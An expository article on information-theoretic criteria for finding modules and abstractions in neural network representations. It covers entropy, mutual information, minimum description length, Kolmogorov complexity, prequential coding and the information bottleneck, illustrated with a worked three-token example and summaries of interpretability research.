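# Modularity and abstraction in learned representations: the information-theoretic approach

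## Bits, latent variables and modules: the concepts needed

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. The activations that a trained network produces for an input make up its learned representation of that input. The representation is called "learned" because developers don't decide what the numbers should stand for. They design a training procedure, which adjusts the network until its outputs are good. Interpretability researchers try to find out after training what the activations stand for and how the network's later steps use them.

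*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps: breaking the network into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and testing those hypotheses. A bad choice of parts spoils the other two steps. If what a part does depends mostly on the rest of the network, describing that part means describing the whole network.

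The architecture is already divided into single neurons, attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) and layers, but these have mostly been disappointing as parts for analysis. Sharkey and colleagues note that single neurons and attention heads each respond to several different kinds of input, and that some representations in language models seem to spread over several layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) still lists the choice of parts among the field's core open problems.

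Information theory, the mathematics of codes and messages, gives one criterion for choosing abstractions. The central claim is that a good set of abstractions describes the observed variables with few latent variables and little duplicated information. Proponents hope that a person can also understand these latent variables one at a time.

### Observed and latent variables

The observed variables are the quantities that a representation has to account for. They may be the words of a text or, in studies of the network itself, the activations of one of its layers. A latent variable, or latent, is a variable posited to explain the observed ones. In *Condensation*, Abram Demski (2025) gives the example of repeated flips of a coin whose bias is unknown. The flips are observed and the bias is latent. No single flip shows the bias, but it accounts for everything the flips have in common, so someone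 who knew the bias could learn nothing about one flip from another.

Demski's essay introduces condensation, a theory by Sam Eisenstat. Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* (2026) describes the theory's subject as how descriptions of the world are organized into conceptual parts. It is not obvious whether there is a right organization. Gillen and Chiang's *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) notes that a model of the world can often be divided in many ways, depending on the modeller's starting assumptions and on details of implementation, but that quite different modellers would seemingly arrive at some of the same concepts. A criterion based on economy is meant to identify these shared concepts.

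All of this assumes that the observed variables have already been chosen, and that choice can affect which latents work well. A text can be divided into letters, words or sentences, and latents that explain one division well may explain another badly. Demski reports that Eisenstat avoids the term "observable variables" partly because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame on them.

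### Entropy, or the cost of stating a value

To compare descriptions one needs a unit of cost. The unit is the bit, which is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) defined the entropy of a variable X as

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over the values x that X can take and p(x) is the probability of each. A value with probability 1/2 contributes a cost of one bit, a value with probability 1/8 a cost of three bits, and entropy is the average of these costs, each weighted by how often it falls due.

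Shannon gives the example of a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A code that ignores the probabilities uses two binary digits for every letter. A better code represents A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111. No codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can tell where each letter ends, and the average length is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 digits. The entropy of the source is also 1.75 bits.

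No code can do better on average. In a long sequence of N independent letters, each letter appears about as often as its probability predicts, so almost every sequence that occurs has a probability close to 2 to the power −NH, where H is the entropy per letter. Probabilities add up to 1, so there are only about 2 to the power NH such sequences. Identifying one of them takes about NH binary digits, or H per letter. With fewer digits, there would be too few codewords to give each sequence its own. Other sequences need longer codewords, but they are so rare that they hardly raise the average.

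The argument applies to long messages, and a code for a single symbol can't always reach the bound. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, but recording one flip still takes a whole binary digit. A code saves space only when each codeword covers many flips. Demski points out that this matters for any scheme that sorts information into separate parts, because the parts can't always be coded in bulk.

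Entropy requires probabilities, but a trained network in ordinary use may be deterministic, so the same input always gives the same activations. The probabilities come from the inputs. Across a large collection of texts, each activation takes a range of values with certain frequencies. Any statement about the bits in a layer therefore depends on both the network and the distribution of inputs.

### What variables share

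Two variables X and Y have a joint entropy H(X, Y), the average cost of stating both. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the average cost of stating Y to someone who already has X:

H(Y | X) = H(X, Y) − H(X).

Knowing X never raises the average cost of Y, and it leaves the cost unchanged only if the two are independent. The saving is the mutual information:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y).

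The quantity is symmetric, so X saves as many bits on Y as Y saves on X.

Mutual information is easy to confuse with agreement, but an example from Shannon shows the difference. A line carries 1,000 random binary digits a second and flips one in a hundred by accident. The mutual information between input and output is 919 bits a second, although 990 digits arrive correctly, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong and would need another 81 bits a second to correct them. If the line becomes so noisy that the output is independent of the input, half the digits still match by chance, but the mutual information is zero.

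For more than two variables the corresponding quantity is the total correlation,

TC(X₁, …, Xₙ) = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ).

Total correlation is the number of extra bits needed to code each variable separately instead of coding them all together. It is zero exactly when the variables are independent, and for two variables it equals mutual information.

### Three tokens and a topic

To illustrate these quantities, suppose a fair coin toss decides a topic, animals or tools. We then write three tokens (words or pieces of words, the units in which language models read text), choosing each at random from the topic's two words: "cat" and "dog" for animals, "hammer" and "saw" for tools. One draw might be "dog, cat, dog" and another "saw, saw, hammer", but no draw mixes animals with tools.

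| Quantity | How to count it | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 4 equally likely words | 2 |
| Three tokens, each coded alone | 2 + 2 + 2 | 6 |
| Two tokens together | 8 equally likely pairs | 3 |
| Three tokens together | 16 equally likely triples | 4 |
| Total correlation of the three | 6 − 4 | 2 |

Encoding the tokens in order gives the same joint figure of 4 bits. The first token takes 2 bits and reveals the topic, so the second and third take only 1 bit each. Any two tokens have 1 bit of mutual information, which is the topic. There are three such pairs, but the total correlation is 2 bits, not 3, because the topic has to be encoded once and only the other two copies are redundant. With n tokens, separate encoding takes 2n bits and joint encoding takes n + 1, so the total correlation is n − 1 bits, one for each redundant copy of the topic.

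We can now posit four independent latents: one bit for the topic and, for each of the three tokens, one identity bit that determines which of the topic's two words it is. The topic and a token's own identity bit together determine that token. The latents total 1 + 3 = 4 bits, exactly the joint entropy, so the description omits no information and counts none twice. Under the central claim, this is a good pattern.

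Total code length alone does not single out this set of latents, however. One big latent with sixteen values, a serial number for the whole triple, also takes 4 bits and has no parts. We could also keep four bits but replace the first identity bit with a bit for whether the first two tokens are the same word. The new latents are still independent and still take 4 bits in total, but recovering the first token now requires three of them instead of two. Demski points out that codes which are optimal in Shannon's sense tend to look like gibberish, since making a code shorter does not require making it readable. In *Condensation & Relevance* (2026), he argues that splitting information up is still useful because a person who needs only some of it can then fetch only the relevant chunks. So "few latents" has to mean more than a short total code, and each theory that starts from compression has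 to add something to it.

### Two meanings of "redundancy"

The literature uses "redundancy" in two senses, one undesirable and one desirable. In the first sense, redundancy means that more than one latent holds the same bits. Demski illustrates this with a library of reference notebooks. If the notebooks on fluid mechanics and population dynamics each contain a full introduction to differential equations, anyone who needs both notebooks carries that introduction twice, so it would be better to put it in a separate notebook. In the three-token example, storing each raw token as its own latent duplicates the topic in the same way.

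In the second sense, redundancy means that a latent can be recovered from several different parts of the data. The topic is redundant in this way, because if "saw" appears in any position, the topic is tools, regardless of the other two tokens. The first token's identity bit is not, because the other two tokens carry no information about whether the first was "cat" or "dog". Gillen and Chiang distinguish a strong form, where every single observed variable is enough to recover the latent, from a weak form, where any one variable may be missing but all the others may be needed. By this standard, recoverability marks a good latent, since different observers are likely to find a quantity that many observations reveal independently.

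The two senses of redundancy fit together because one concerns repetition among the observed variables and the other concerns repetition among the latents. The topic appears in all three observed tokens, so one can recover it from any of them, and a description that states it once saves 2 bits. A description whose latents repeat information loses some or all of that saving. Shannon applied the word to the data, defining a source's redundancy as the fraction by which its entropy falls short of the maximum its alphabet allows. That is one third for the three tokens (4 bits out of a possible 6) and, by his estimate, roughly half for ordinary English. One of his checks on the English figure was to delete letters and have someone restore them, which tests recoverability.

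### Modules and partitions

A module is a part of a network or representation that does most of its processing internally and exchanges little information with the rest. Whether something is a module depends on where one draws the borders. A partition is one way of dividing the network's units into candidate modules. The units may be neurons or directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of neurons, such as those that sparse autoencoders are built to find.

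Choosing how to divide a network into modules is a separate problem. Amer and Maul (2019), in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks*, treat a network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and connections as edges, and look for groups with dense connections inside and sparse ones between. They note that the number and sizes of the groups are not known in advance. Minimizing traffic between modules is not enough to choose a division, because putting the whole network in a single module always reduces that traffic to zero.

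The word "modular" can describe a representation whose variables divide into groups or a network whose computation divides into parts, and either property can occur without the other. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2025) proposes one version of modularity in representations, in which the parts of one concept interact in more complex ways with each other than with the parts of another concept.

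Suppose a network reads the three tokens and ends with four activations, one for the topic bit and one for each identity bit, but every unit in its earlier layers feeds all four. Its final representation divides perfectly, but the computation that produces it doesn't. Now suppose a network has two unconnected halves that each read all three tokens and compute the topic bit. Its computation divides perfectly, but both halves store the topic bit, so they have one bit of mutual information even though no signal passes between them.

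Experiments show a similar gap between how a network is wired and what its parts do. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2021) varied how separate the modules' wiring was in simple networks and measured how far each module specialized in its own sub-task. The modules specialized only when the separation was extreme. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) argues that divided wiring is useful only insofar as it supports distinct functions, and that strict borders in the wiring may even do harm because distinct functions often have to share information. Its method therefore identifies modules from the activations rather than the weights.

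Whether a partition is useful for interpretability depends on how much information its modules exchange. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025) aims to split a model's computation into modules and interpret each in isolation, and states that this is feasible only if the modules interact very little. Ordinary training does not necessarily produce such a network, so the paper adds a measure of separability to the training objective.

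## Minimum description length: when a shared part pays for itself

The codes for the three tokens assumed a reader who already knew that "cat" and "dog" belong to one topic and "hammer" and "saw" to the other. Someone has to tell the reader this, and that takes bits too. The minimum description length principle (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, counts them. The best model M of some data D is the one that minimizes

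L(M) + L(D | M),

where L(M) is the number of bits it takes to state the model and L(D | M) is the number it takes to state the data with the model's help. A code that sends the model first and the data second is a two-part code.

Two descriptions that looked equally good before differ in total length once the model is counted. Each draw takes 4 bits whether it is encoded as a serial number for the whole triple or as a topic bit and three identity bits. But to decode serial numbers, the reader needs a codebook of all 16 permitted triples, which takes 16 × 6 = 96 bits at 2 bits per token. The other description needs only a table of the two words in each topic (4 × 2 = 8 bits) and a short rule for combining the parts. With ten tokens instead of three, the codebook grows to 2,048 rows of 20 bits, or 40,960 bits, while the topic table stays at 8 bits.

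Minimizing the same sum discourages memorization. If the model contains the whole dataset, the second part is empty, but the model is as long as the data. The topic table and its rule save 2 bits per draw compared with coding each token alone. If they take 50 bits together, they make the total description shorter from the 26th draw.

### The shortest program

L(M) depends on the language used to state the model. Kolmogorov complexity limits how much this matters. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x in a fixed programming language. The conditional version, K(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. A million alternating zeros and ones have a low K, because a short loop prints them. For a million coin flips, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the list itself.

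Switching to another language changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x, because we can put an interpreter for the old language in front of the old program, and the interpreter has the same length whatever the program prints. The constant hardly matters for a very large x, but it can decide which of two models is shorter when the difference in length is small. If the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, a change of language can reverse the order of two models whose lengths differ by 50 bits.

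No algorithm can compute K(x) for every x. Testing every program shorter than the best one found so far can fail, because some programs never stop and no general method can identify them. A program that outputs x proves that K(x) is at most the program's length, but usually nobody can prove that no shorter one exists. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, use a computable substitute that considers only programs within a time and memory limit. This substitute approaches K, up to a constant, as the limit rises.

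### When reuse pays

Suppose that a pattern takes L bits to write out and occurs n times. Writing it out every time takes nL bits. The alternative is to write it once, in a library, and to put a reference of r bits wherever it occurs, which takes L + nr bits. Sharing is shorter when

nL > L + nr, or equivalently n > L / (L − r),

provided that L is greater than r. If the reference is as long as the pattern, sharing never pays. With L = 12 and r = 10, both methods take 72 bits at six uses, and sharing pays from the seventh (82 bits against 84).

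The length of a reference depends on the rest of the library. Ten bits can single out one of 1,024 entries. If the library doubles and every reference takes 11 bits, the same 12-bit pattern has to occur thirteen times before sharing it shortens the description. If the pattern is so common that an efficient code gives it a 4-bit reference, two uses are enough. So the shortest description has a library of long or frequent patterns and leaves rare, short ones written out in place. Entries can refer to other entries and can have blanks to fill in, like the arguments of a function in a computer program.

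This makes the central claim precise and also qualifies it, because duplicated information is wasteful only above the threshold. Below it, a second copy takes fewer bits to describe than a shared part, so a good description keeps the duplicate.

### From shared parts to compositional representations

Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, apply this reasoning to learned representations. Let Z be a table of a layer's activations, with one row for each input. They assume that the shortest program for printing Z first writes a "sentence" for each row, a sequence of discrete symbols in a private code rather than in English, and then converts the sentences into activations. The length of this program has four terms:

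| Term | What the bits state | Example for images of scenes |
|---|---|---|
| K(p_w) | The language: how probable each sentence is | Which combinations of objects are common |
| K(W \| p_w) | The sentences W | The objects in each scene and their relations |
| K(f) | The rule f that turns sentences into activations | Look up a vector for each object and join them |
| K(Z \| W, f) | Corrections | Whatever the symbols fail to capture |

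The program chooses the language, the sentences and the rule jointly, so that the total is as small as possible. The compositionality of the representation is then a ratio:

C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z | W).

The numerator is the sum of all four terms. The denominator is the number of bits needed to describe the activations once the sentences are known, which is the sum of the last two terms. A representation scores high if it takes many bits to describe but a simple rule builds it from its parts.

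In an invented example, the language takes 100 bits, the sentences 9,000, the rule 500 and the corrections 400, so the ratio is 10,000 / 900, or about 11. If no simple rule exists and f has to be a lookup table of 8,600 bits, with an arbitrary vector for each sentence, the ratio falls to 18,100 / 9,000, or about 2. Idioms such as "kicked the bucket" work like the lookup table, since nobody can derive the meaning from the words. The usual informal definition of compositionality requires only that the parts and structure of an expression determine its meaning, so even an arbitrary function from parts to meanings would qualify.

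The ratio has limits as a test for parts. It depends on the number of inputs, because each additional row of Z needs another sentence while the rule stays the same length. A comparison between two networks must therefore use the same number of inputs for both. The ratio is also uncomputable because K is, though Elmoznino and colleagues offer strategies for estimating it. More important here, the theory assumes a program that divides the representation into symbols. It finds the best symbols for a representation, but it doesn't show that the shortest program of any kind would use symbols.

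Description length can also be used to set the boundaries between modules. *Efficient state-space modularization for planning* (McNamee, Wolpert and Lengyel, 2016) divides an environment into modules to minimize the average description length of planning in it. This balances the complexity of planning within modules against that of planning across them.

A hypothetical town illustrates how such a balance can arise. It has 64 places in eight districts of eight. Naming a place among all 64 takes 6 bits, so a route of ten stops takes 60. If the code uses districts, the first stop still takes 6 bits. Each later stop takes 1 bit to state whether the district changes, 3 bits to name the place within its district, and 3 more to name any new district. A ten-stop route then takes 42 bits if it stays in one district and 69 if it changes district at every stop. The districts save bits whenever such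 a route has fewer than six changes.

Good borders are therefore ones that routes seldom cross. A single module for everything would have no crossings but would use 6 bits at every stop, so this criterion doesn't automatically favour it, as one that only minimized traffic between modules would. McNamee and colleagues report that the divisions their theory selects give a unified account of a range of behavioural and neural phenomena that had seemed unrelated. Their evidence concerns humans and animals, who have to plan with limited working memory, and doesn't show that trained networks divide their representations in this way.

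### Measuring a model by how it learns

For a neural network, it is unclear what to use as L(M). Prequential coding (short for "predictive sequential") avoids the question by never encoding the model itself. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains it as a protocol between two people. Alice has a set of inputs and their labels, and Bob has only the inputs. They have identical copies of the untrained network and have agreed on how to train it.

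Alice encodes the first label using the network's current prediction, so a label to which the network gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Bob decodes it. Both then train their copies on that example, which keeps the copies identical, and Alice encodes the second label with the updated network. The total is

L_preq = Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θᵢ₋₁),

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the i-th input and label, and θᵢ₋₁ stands for the network's weights after the first i − 1 examples. Bob ends up with all the labels and, if he completes the agreed training, with the trained network as well, although Alice never sent a weight. A network that finds the regularities early makes most labels cheap, so the total is low.

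Some of these bits describe the labels and some describe the model. To isolate the model's share, Donoway and colleagues subtract what the final network would need for equally many new examples. They call the difference the excess description length:

EDL = L_preq − n × (test loss of the final network per example).

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, subtract the bits the final network needs for the training labels themselves, which gives the prequential regret. This differs most from the excess description length when a network memorizes. Suppose that 1,000 labels are coin flips and the network memorizes them, while its predictions on new examples stay at chance. Sending the labels takes about 1,000 bits. Sending 1,000 new labels would also take 1,000 bits, so the excess description length is zero. The final network needs almost no bits for the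 memorized labels, so the regret is about 1,000 bits. The excess description length measures what the network learned about the source of the data, and the regret also includes what it stored about the particular sample.

Donoway and colleagues prove that the excess description length is never negative on average if no training step is expected to worsen performance on new data. Training far past the best stopping point breaks this condition. They support their interpretation with toy models and leave experiments to a companion paper. In one toy model, the data contain several separate kinds of input, and a rule applies to only one of them. If that kind makes up 5% of inputs and the rule saves 1 bit on each, the average improves by about 0.05 bits per example. A mechanism that a network rarely needs therefore has little effect on any average code length, however important it is when used.

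### How many bits are in the weights?

Measuring L(M) directly means counting the bits needed to describe the weights. Storing each weight as a 32-bit number gives an upper bound that is usually far too high. Researchers need a better estimate for training and for finding a model's parts, since some methods use description length to choose features or components of the weights.

Developers often discourage complicated networks by penalizing the size of the weights, either their absolute values (L1) or their squares (L2), but a small weight can still carry a lot of information. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, point out that such penalties ignore precision. In principle, a network could store an entire body of text in the digits of a single small weight. Abudy and colleagues therefore write each weight as a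 fraction and count the bits in its numerator and denominator. The weight 0.02234, which is 1117/50,000, has a longer code than the larger weight 0.1, which is 1/10. They also count the bits that describe the network's units and connections.

They tested this measure on six artificial languages. For each language, they had a small recurrent network (one that reads a string symbol by symbol) that predicts the next symbol with exactly the right probabilities. They included this network in the starting population of a genetic algorithm, which randomly changes networks and keeps the better-scoring ones, and checked whether the search kept it. The last four columns show how much the final network's code length on test strings exceeds the theoretical best.

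| Language | Bits in correct network | Bits in MDL's final network | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some a's, then as many b's | 139 | 139 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| The same with c's added | 241 | 241 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Matched parentheses | 113 | 113 | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Matched parentheses and brackets | 579 | 327 | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
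| Nested additions | 967 | 431 | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| A fragment of English | 870 | 414 | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

For the fourth language, the MDL search shortened the correct network's description by 252 bits and lengthened the encoding of the training data by about 9 bits, so the two-part sum fell. The L2 search arrived at a network that encoded the training data in about 125 fewer bits but took 1,669 more bits to describe, and it predicted new strings much worse.

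These results show that MDL preserves or shortens a good solution once a search has found it. They are weaker evidence that MDL helps a search find one, although a genetic run under MDL had produced the correct network for matched parentheses. The bit count isn't differentiable, so gradient descent, the standard way to train networks, can't minimize it. Abudy and colleagues ran gradient descent on three of the languages with L1, with L2 and with no penalty, and each time the network drifted away from the correct solution. They did no gradient-descent run with MDL for comparison, so their experiments don't fully support the claim that MDL selects perfect solutions "independently of the optimization algorithm."

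The other difficulty is that many settings of the weights compute the same function. Swapping two hidden neurons along with all their connections changes the list of weights but not the function. A code that specifies the exact weights therefore uses bits on differences that have no effect.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, handle this by coding a region instead of a point. Consider all weight settings whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the best. If they fill a fraction v of the whole space of weights, it takes about log(1/v) bits to direct someone to them. In the classical case the loss rises like a bowl in each of d directions, the acceptable region has a width of about √ε in each, and its volume shrinks as ε to the power d/2. With n data points the appropriate tolerance is about 1/n, so the model takes about (d/2) log n bits. In a neural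 network some directions are flat or nearly flat. The volume then shrinks more slowly, roughly as ε to the power λ, and the leading term becomes

λ log n, with λ smaller than d/2.

The number λ is the learning coefficient from singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that studies such flat regions. With two weights and a million data points, a bowl has λ = 1 and takes about 20 bits. A valley in which one weight has no effect has λ = 1/2 and takes 10, and a flatter shape with λ = 1/4 takes 5.

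Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large language model, so Urdshals and colleagues estimated it by sampling weights near the trained ones. They compared the estimates with how far the weights could be compressed, using models of up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. For each checkpoint, they rounded the weights to fewer and fewer possible values until the loss had risen by 0.5. Models with a higher estimated λ reached that loss with less rounding, and the relation was linear over a large range of checkpoints, with R² = 0.98 for the models in the main comparison.

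The fit is close, but it leaves out some checkpoints. Both quantities also rise during training, so part of the agreement could come from that shared trend. The paper acknowledges that the estimates of λ are sensitive to their settings. The result supports using λ to measure how much a whole network holds, but it doesn't show how much each part holds.

An ideal objective would find any regularity in the weights, not only flat directions or simple fractions. Shaw and colleagues prove that such objectives exist for transformers, the architecture of most language models. In their construction, additional embeddings in front of the input hold a program, and the remaining weights act as its interpreter. Each such network can then be given a code about as long as its program. For any dataset, as the limits on layers and context grow, the length of the best two-part code comes within a constant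 of the shortest possible.

They also built a version of the objective that gradient descent can minimize. It gives each weight a probability distribution instead of a value, and weights that need less precision take fewer bits. They tried it on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. A network with weights they had compiled by hand took about 870 bits and was right on all of the longer test strings. Starting from random weights, training with the same objective produced a network of about 2.8 million bits that was right on 60.4% of them, while ordinary training reached 56.4%. All three networks fitted the training strings perfectly. The optimizer thus failed to find the correct solution, even though that solution takes less than one three-thousandth as many model bits as the network it produced.

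### Does compression imply generalization?

MDL is supposed to favour models that predict new data well, because a regularity that shortens the description of a large sample is unlikely to be an accident. Yang and colleagues tested this for image classifiers. They trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, standard collections of small images with 10 and 100 classes, varying the depth, batch size, dropout, penalty on weights and random seed. For each network, they computed the prequential regret in 40 blocks of data and compared it with the generalization gap, the difference in performance between new and training images.

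On CIFAR-10, regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap in both loss and classification errors. An older estimate of how much information the weights hold about the training data had correlations of 0.25 and 0.08, respectively. The best alternative, which combines information in the weights with information in the activations, had correlations of 0.84 and 0.72. The results on CIFAR-100 were similarly strong, apart from three networks that had barely learned the training data and had negative regret.

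The high correlation is less surprising than it looks, because the code length of each block in a prequential code is the loss of a network on images it has not yet seen. Subtracting the training loss gives something close to a generalization gap summed over training. The regret is useful because it needs no separate test set, but the correlation doesn't show that a short description of the weights causes good generalization.

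Yang and colleagues also prove that, on average, the regret is at least the description length of the trained weights, in a code that gives short codewords to weights that the training procedure often produces. The proof requires the training labels to be at least as probable under the trained network as they are among all the labelings that would have led to the same weights. This condition fails when a network underfits or when it memorizes so strongly that the weights identify the labels, and nobody can check it directly for a real network.

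The bound on test error derived from description length isn't a useful guarantee. The proof codes the weights together with the choice of which m out of m + n examples form the training set, and divides the allowed probability of failure by the number of such choices. If a network gets every training example right and all n test examples wrong, only one of the possible splits produces that result. The probability of drawing that split at random is still higher than the divided failure probability, so the bound as stated can't exclude even this network, however low the regret. The case for a link between compression and generalization in these networks rests on the correlations.

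### Short is not the same as separable

Even a perfect measurement of description length would not settle whether a representation has distinct parts. The shortest program for a dataset looks like noise to a reader, because any regularity worth exploiting could be used to make the program shorter. Reuse creates shared parts, as the library example shows, but only to save bits, and further compression can mix those parts together.

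The three-token example shows that minimizing total length does little to prevent this. Replacing the first identity bit with a bit for whether the first two tokens match left the data's length at 4 bits per draw. Counting the model's length favors the identity bits only slightly, because with the match bit the decoder needs one more operation to recover the first token. That operation might add 10 bits to L(M) once, which is 0.25% of the 4,000 bits needed to encode 1,000 draws. Even this preference could disappear in a language where "same as the next word" is a basic operation, since it falls within the constant that Kolmogorov complexity leaves undetermined.

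Abudy and colleagues suggest that the smaller networks MDL selects may be easier to analyse, but they did not test whether people can understand them part by part. Condensation instead files each piece of information under the observed variables it concerns, so it counts the bits that must be read to recover the first token as well as the bits needed to store all three.

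## The information bottleneck: keeping only what predicts

A minimum description length code lets a reader restore the data exactly, but many tasks need much less information. For example, to guess the third token of a triple from the first, a reader only needs to know whether the first is an animal or a tool. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) proposes compressing data by keeping only what helps to predict a second variable.

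Lossy compression discards information. Shannon's rate-distortion theory gives the fewest bits (the rate) needed to keep the average error (the distortion) below a chosen level. Martínez (2024), in *The Information-Processing Perspective on Categorization*, uses the example of a fair coin. Recording each toss without error takes 1 bit. Guessing takes no bits but is wrong half the time. Using half a bit per toss reduces the error rate to 11%.

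Someone has to decide beforehand what counts as an error, and that is hard for most data. Tishby and colleagues use recorded speech as their example. A transcript has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave, so the recording can be compressed much further if only the words matter. Identifying the speaker depends on different features. They solve this by using a second variable, such as the transcript or the speaker's name, to define what matters.

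### The trade-off

Let X be the variable to compress, Y the variable to predict, and T the compressed version of X. An encoder is a rule p(t | x) that gives the probability of each codeword t for each input x. The encoder has access only to X, so T can carry information about Y only by way of X. The bottleneck picks the encoder that minimizes

I(X; T) − β I(T; Y).

The first term is the number of bits that T keeps about X. This can be less than the entropy of T. For example, if the encoder appends a fair coin flip to its output, the entropy of T rises by one bit and I(X; T) stays the same. The second term is the number of bits that T provides about Y, which can't exceed either I(X; Y) or I(X; T).

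Another bit about X is worth keeping only if it adds at least 1/β bits about Y. At β = 0, the best encoder gives every input the same codeword. As β grows, the best encoder also keeps information about X that predicts Y less strongly.

In the three-token data, let X be the first token, with its topic bit and its identity bit, and let Y be the third.

| What T keeps | I(X; T) | I(T; Y) | Objective | Value at β = 2 |
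|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The topic | 1 | 1 | 1 − β | −1 |
| The identity bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The whole token | 2 | 1 | 2 − β | 0 |

When β is below 1, keeping nothing is best for any data, because a bit about X never gives more than one bit about Y. When β is above 1, keeping only the topic is best, and it scores one bit better than keeping the whole token, however large β is. Statisticians call such a T a minimal sufficient statistic, meaning that it holds everything X reveals about Y and nothing else.

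Few real datasets are this clean. Suppose that one time in ten the third token comes from the wrong topic. Keeping the first token's topic still takes 1 bit but now gives only 0.53 bits about the third token, and no encoder gets more than 0.64 bits about Y for each bit it keeps about X. Keeping nothing is now best until β reaches about 1.6. Above that, the best encoder records the topic with some errors, which become less frequent as β rises.

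### Solving for the encoder

Tishby and colleagues proved that the best encoder satisfies three equations at once. In bits, they are

p(t | x) = p(t) · 2^(−β D(x, t)) / Z(x)

p(t) = Σ p(x) p(t | x)

p(y | t) = Σ p(y | x) p(x | t),

where the sums run over x and Z(x) makes the probabilities for each x add up to 1. D(x, t) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p(y | x) and p(y | t), which is the average number of extra bits needed to encode Y if one uses the predictions that go with t when the true input was x. The encoder therefore tends to send x to codewords whose predictions about Y are close to its own. Nobody chose this measure of error in advance. It follows from minimizing the objective.

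Each equation depends on the results of the other two, so the algorithm starts from an arbitrary encoder, computes p(t) and p(y | t), uses them to update the encoder, and repeats.

Suppose the encoder for the three-token data has two codewords, A and B, with β = 2, and starts by giving A a probability of 0.7 for "cat", 0.5 for "dog", and 0.4 for each of "hammer" and "saw". The third token is then an animal with probability 0.6 given A and 0.4 given B. One update gives A a probability of 0.69 for both "cat" and "dog" and 0.31 for both tools. "Cat" and "dog" now have the same probability because the first equation depends on x only through the distribution of Y given x, which is the same for both words. The next three updates raise this probability to 0.84, 0.96 and 0.998, so that A comes to represent animals and B tools.

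Each update raises the odds of animals against tools to the power β, which is 2 here. If β is below 1, repeated updates push the odds towards even, and eventually the codewords no longer distinguish animals from tools.

The loop always converges, but it can stop at a poor solution. If the starting encoder gives every word an even chance of A or B, both codewords lead to the same predictions and no update can separate them. The objective then stays at 0, although a value of −1 is achievable. Tishby and colleagues note that their convergence proof does not imply a unique solution. They suggest raising β gradually and following the solutions as codewords split.

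### The variational version

The sums over x are easy with four words and hopeless with all possible images. The variational information bottleneck replaces the two distributions that depend on those sums with approximations that a network can compute. A fixed or learned distribution r(t) stands in for p(t), and a second network's prediction q(y | t) stands in for p(y | t). Each substitution gives a bound:

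I(X; T) ≤ average of D[p(t | x) ‖ r(t)]

I(T; Y) ≥ H(Y) + average of log₂ q(y | t).

Here D[· ‖ ·] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again. The first bound is too high by the number of bits wasted by coding T with r instead of with its true frequencies. The second is too low by the bits lost to wrong predictions in q. H(Y) doesn't depend on the network, so training can ignore it. Dividing the rest by β gives the quantity to minimize:

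average of −log₂ q(y | t) + (1/β) × average of D[p(t | x) ‖ r(t)].

The first part is the ordinary prediction loss, and the second penalizes information about the input. Typically, the encoder network outputs a mean and a spread for each coordinate of T, the program draws a random value from that range, and the second network predicts Y from it. A coordinate that ignores the input and follows r adds no penalty. It can carry information only if its mean changes with the input or its spread narrows. Training by gradient descent selects the coordinates where this improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

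### The dispute over deep learning

The variational version imposes a bottleneck during training. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed that the bottleneck describes what deep networks should achieve in general. Each layer computes its activations from the previous layer, so information about Y that one layer loses can't reappear in a later one. Each layer is a point on what they called the information plane, whose axes are I(X; T) and I(T; Y), and good layers should lie near the curve of best trade-offs.

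They also argued that compression is necessary for generalization. With K distinct codewords, n training examples and a fixed set of labels, an estimate of I(T; Y) can be too high by an amount on the order of K/√n. The effective K is about 2 to the power I(X; T), so each additional bit T keeps about the input doubles the possible error, and offsetting that takes four times as many examples. But this is a worst-case bound, so it gives a reason to trust compressed representations without showing that uncompressed ones must fail.

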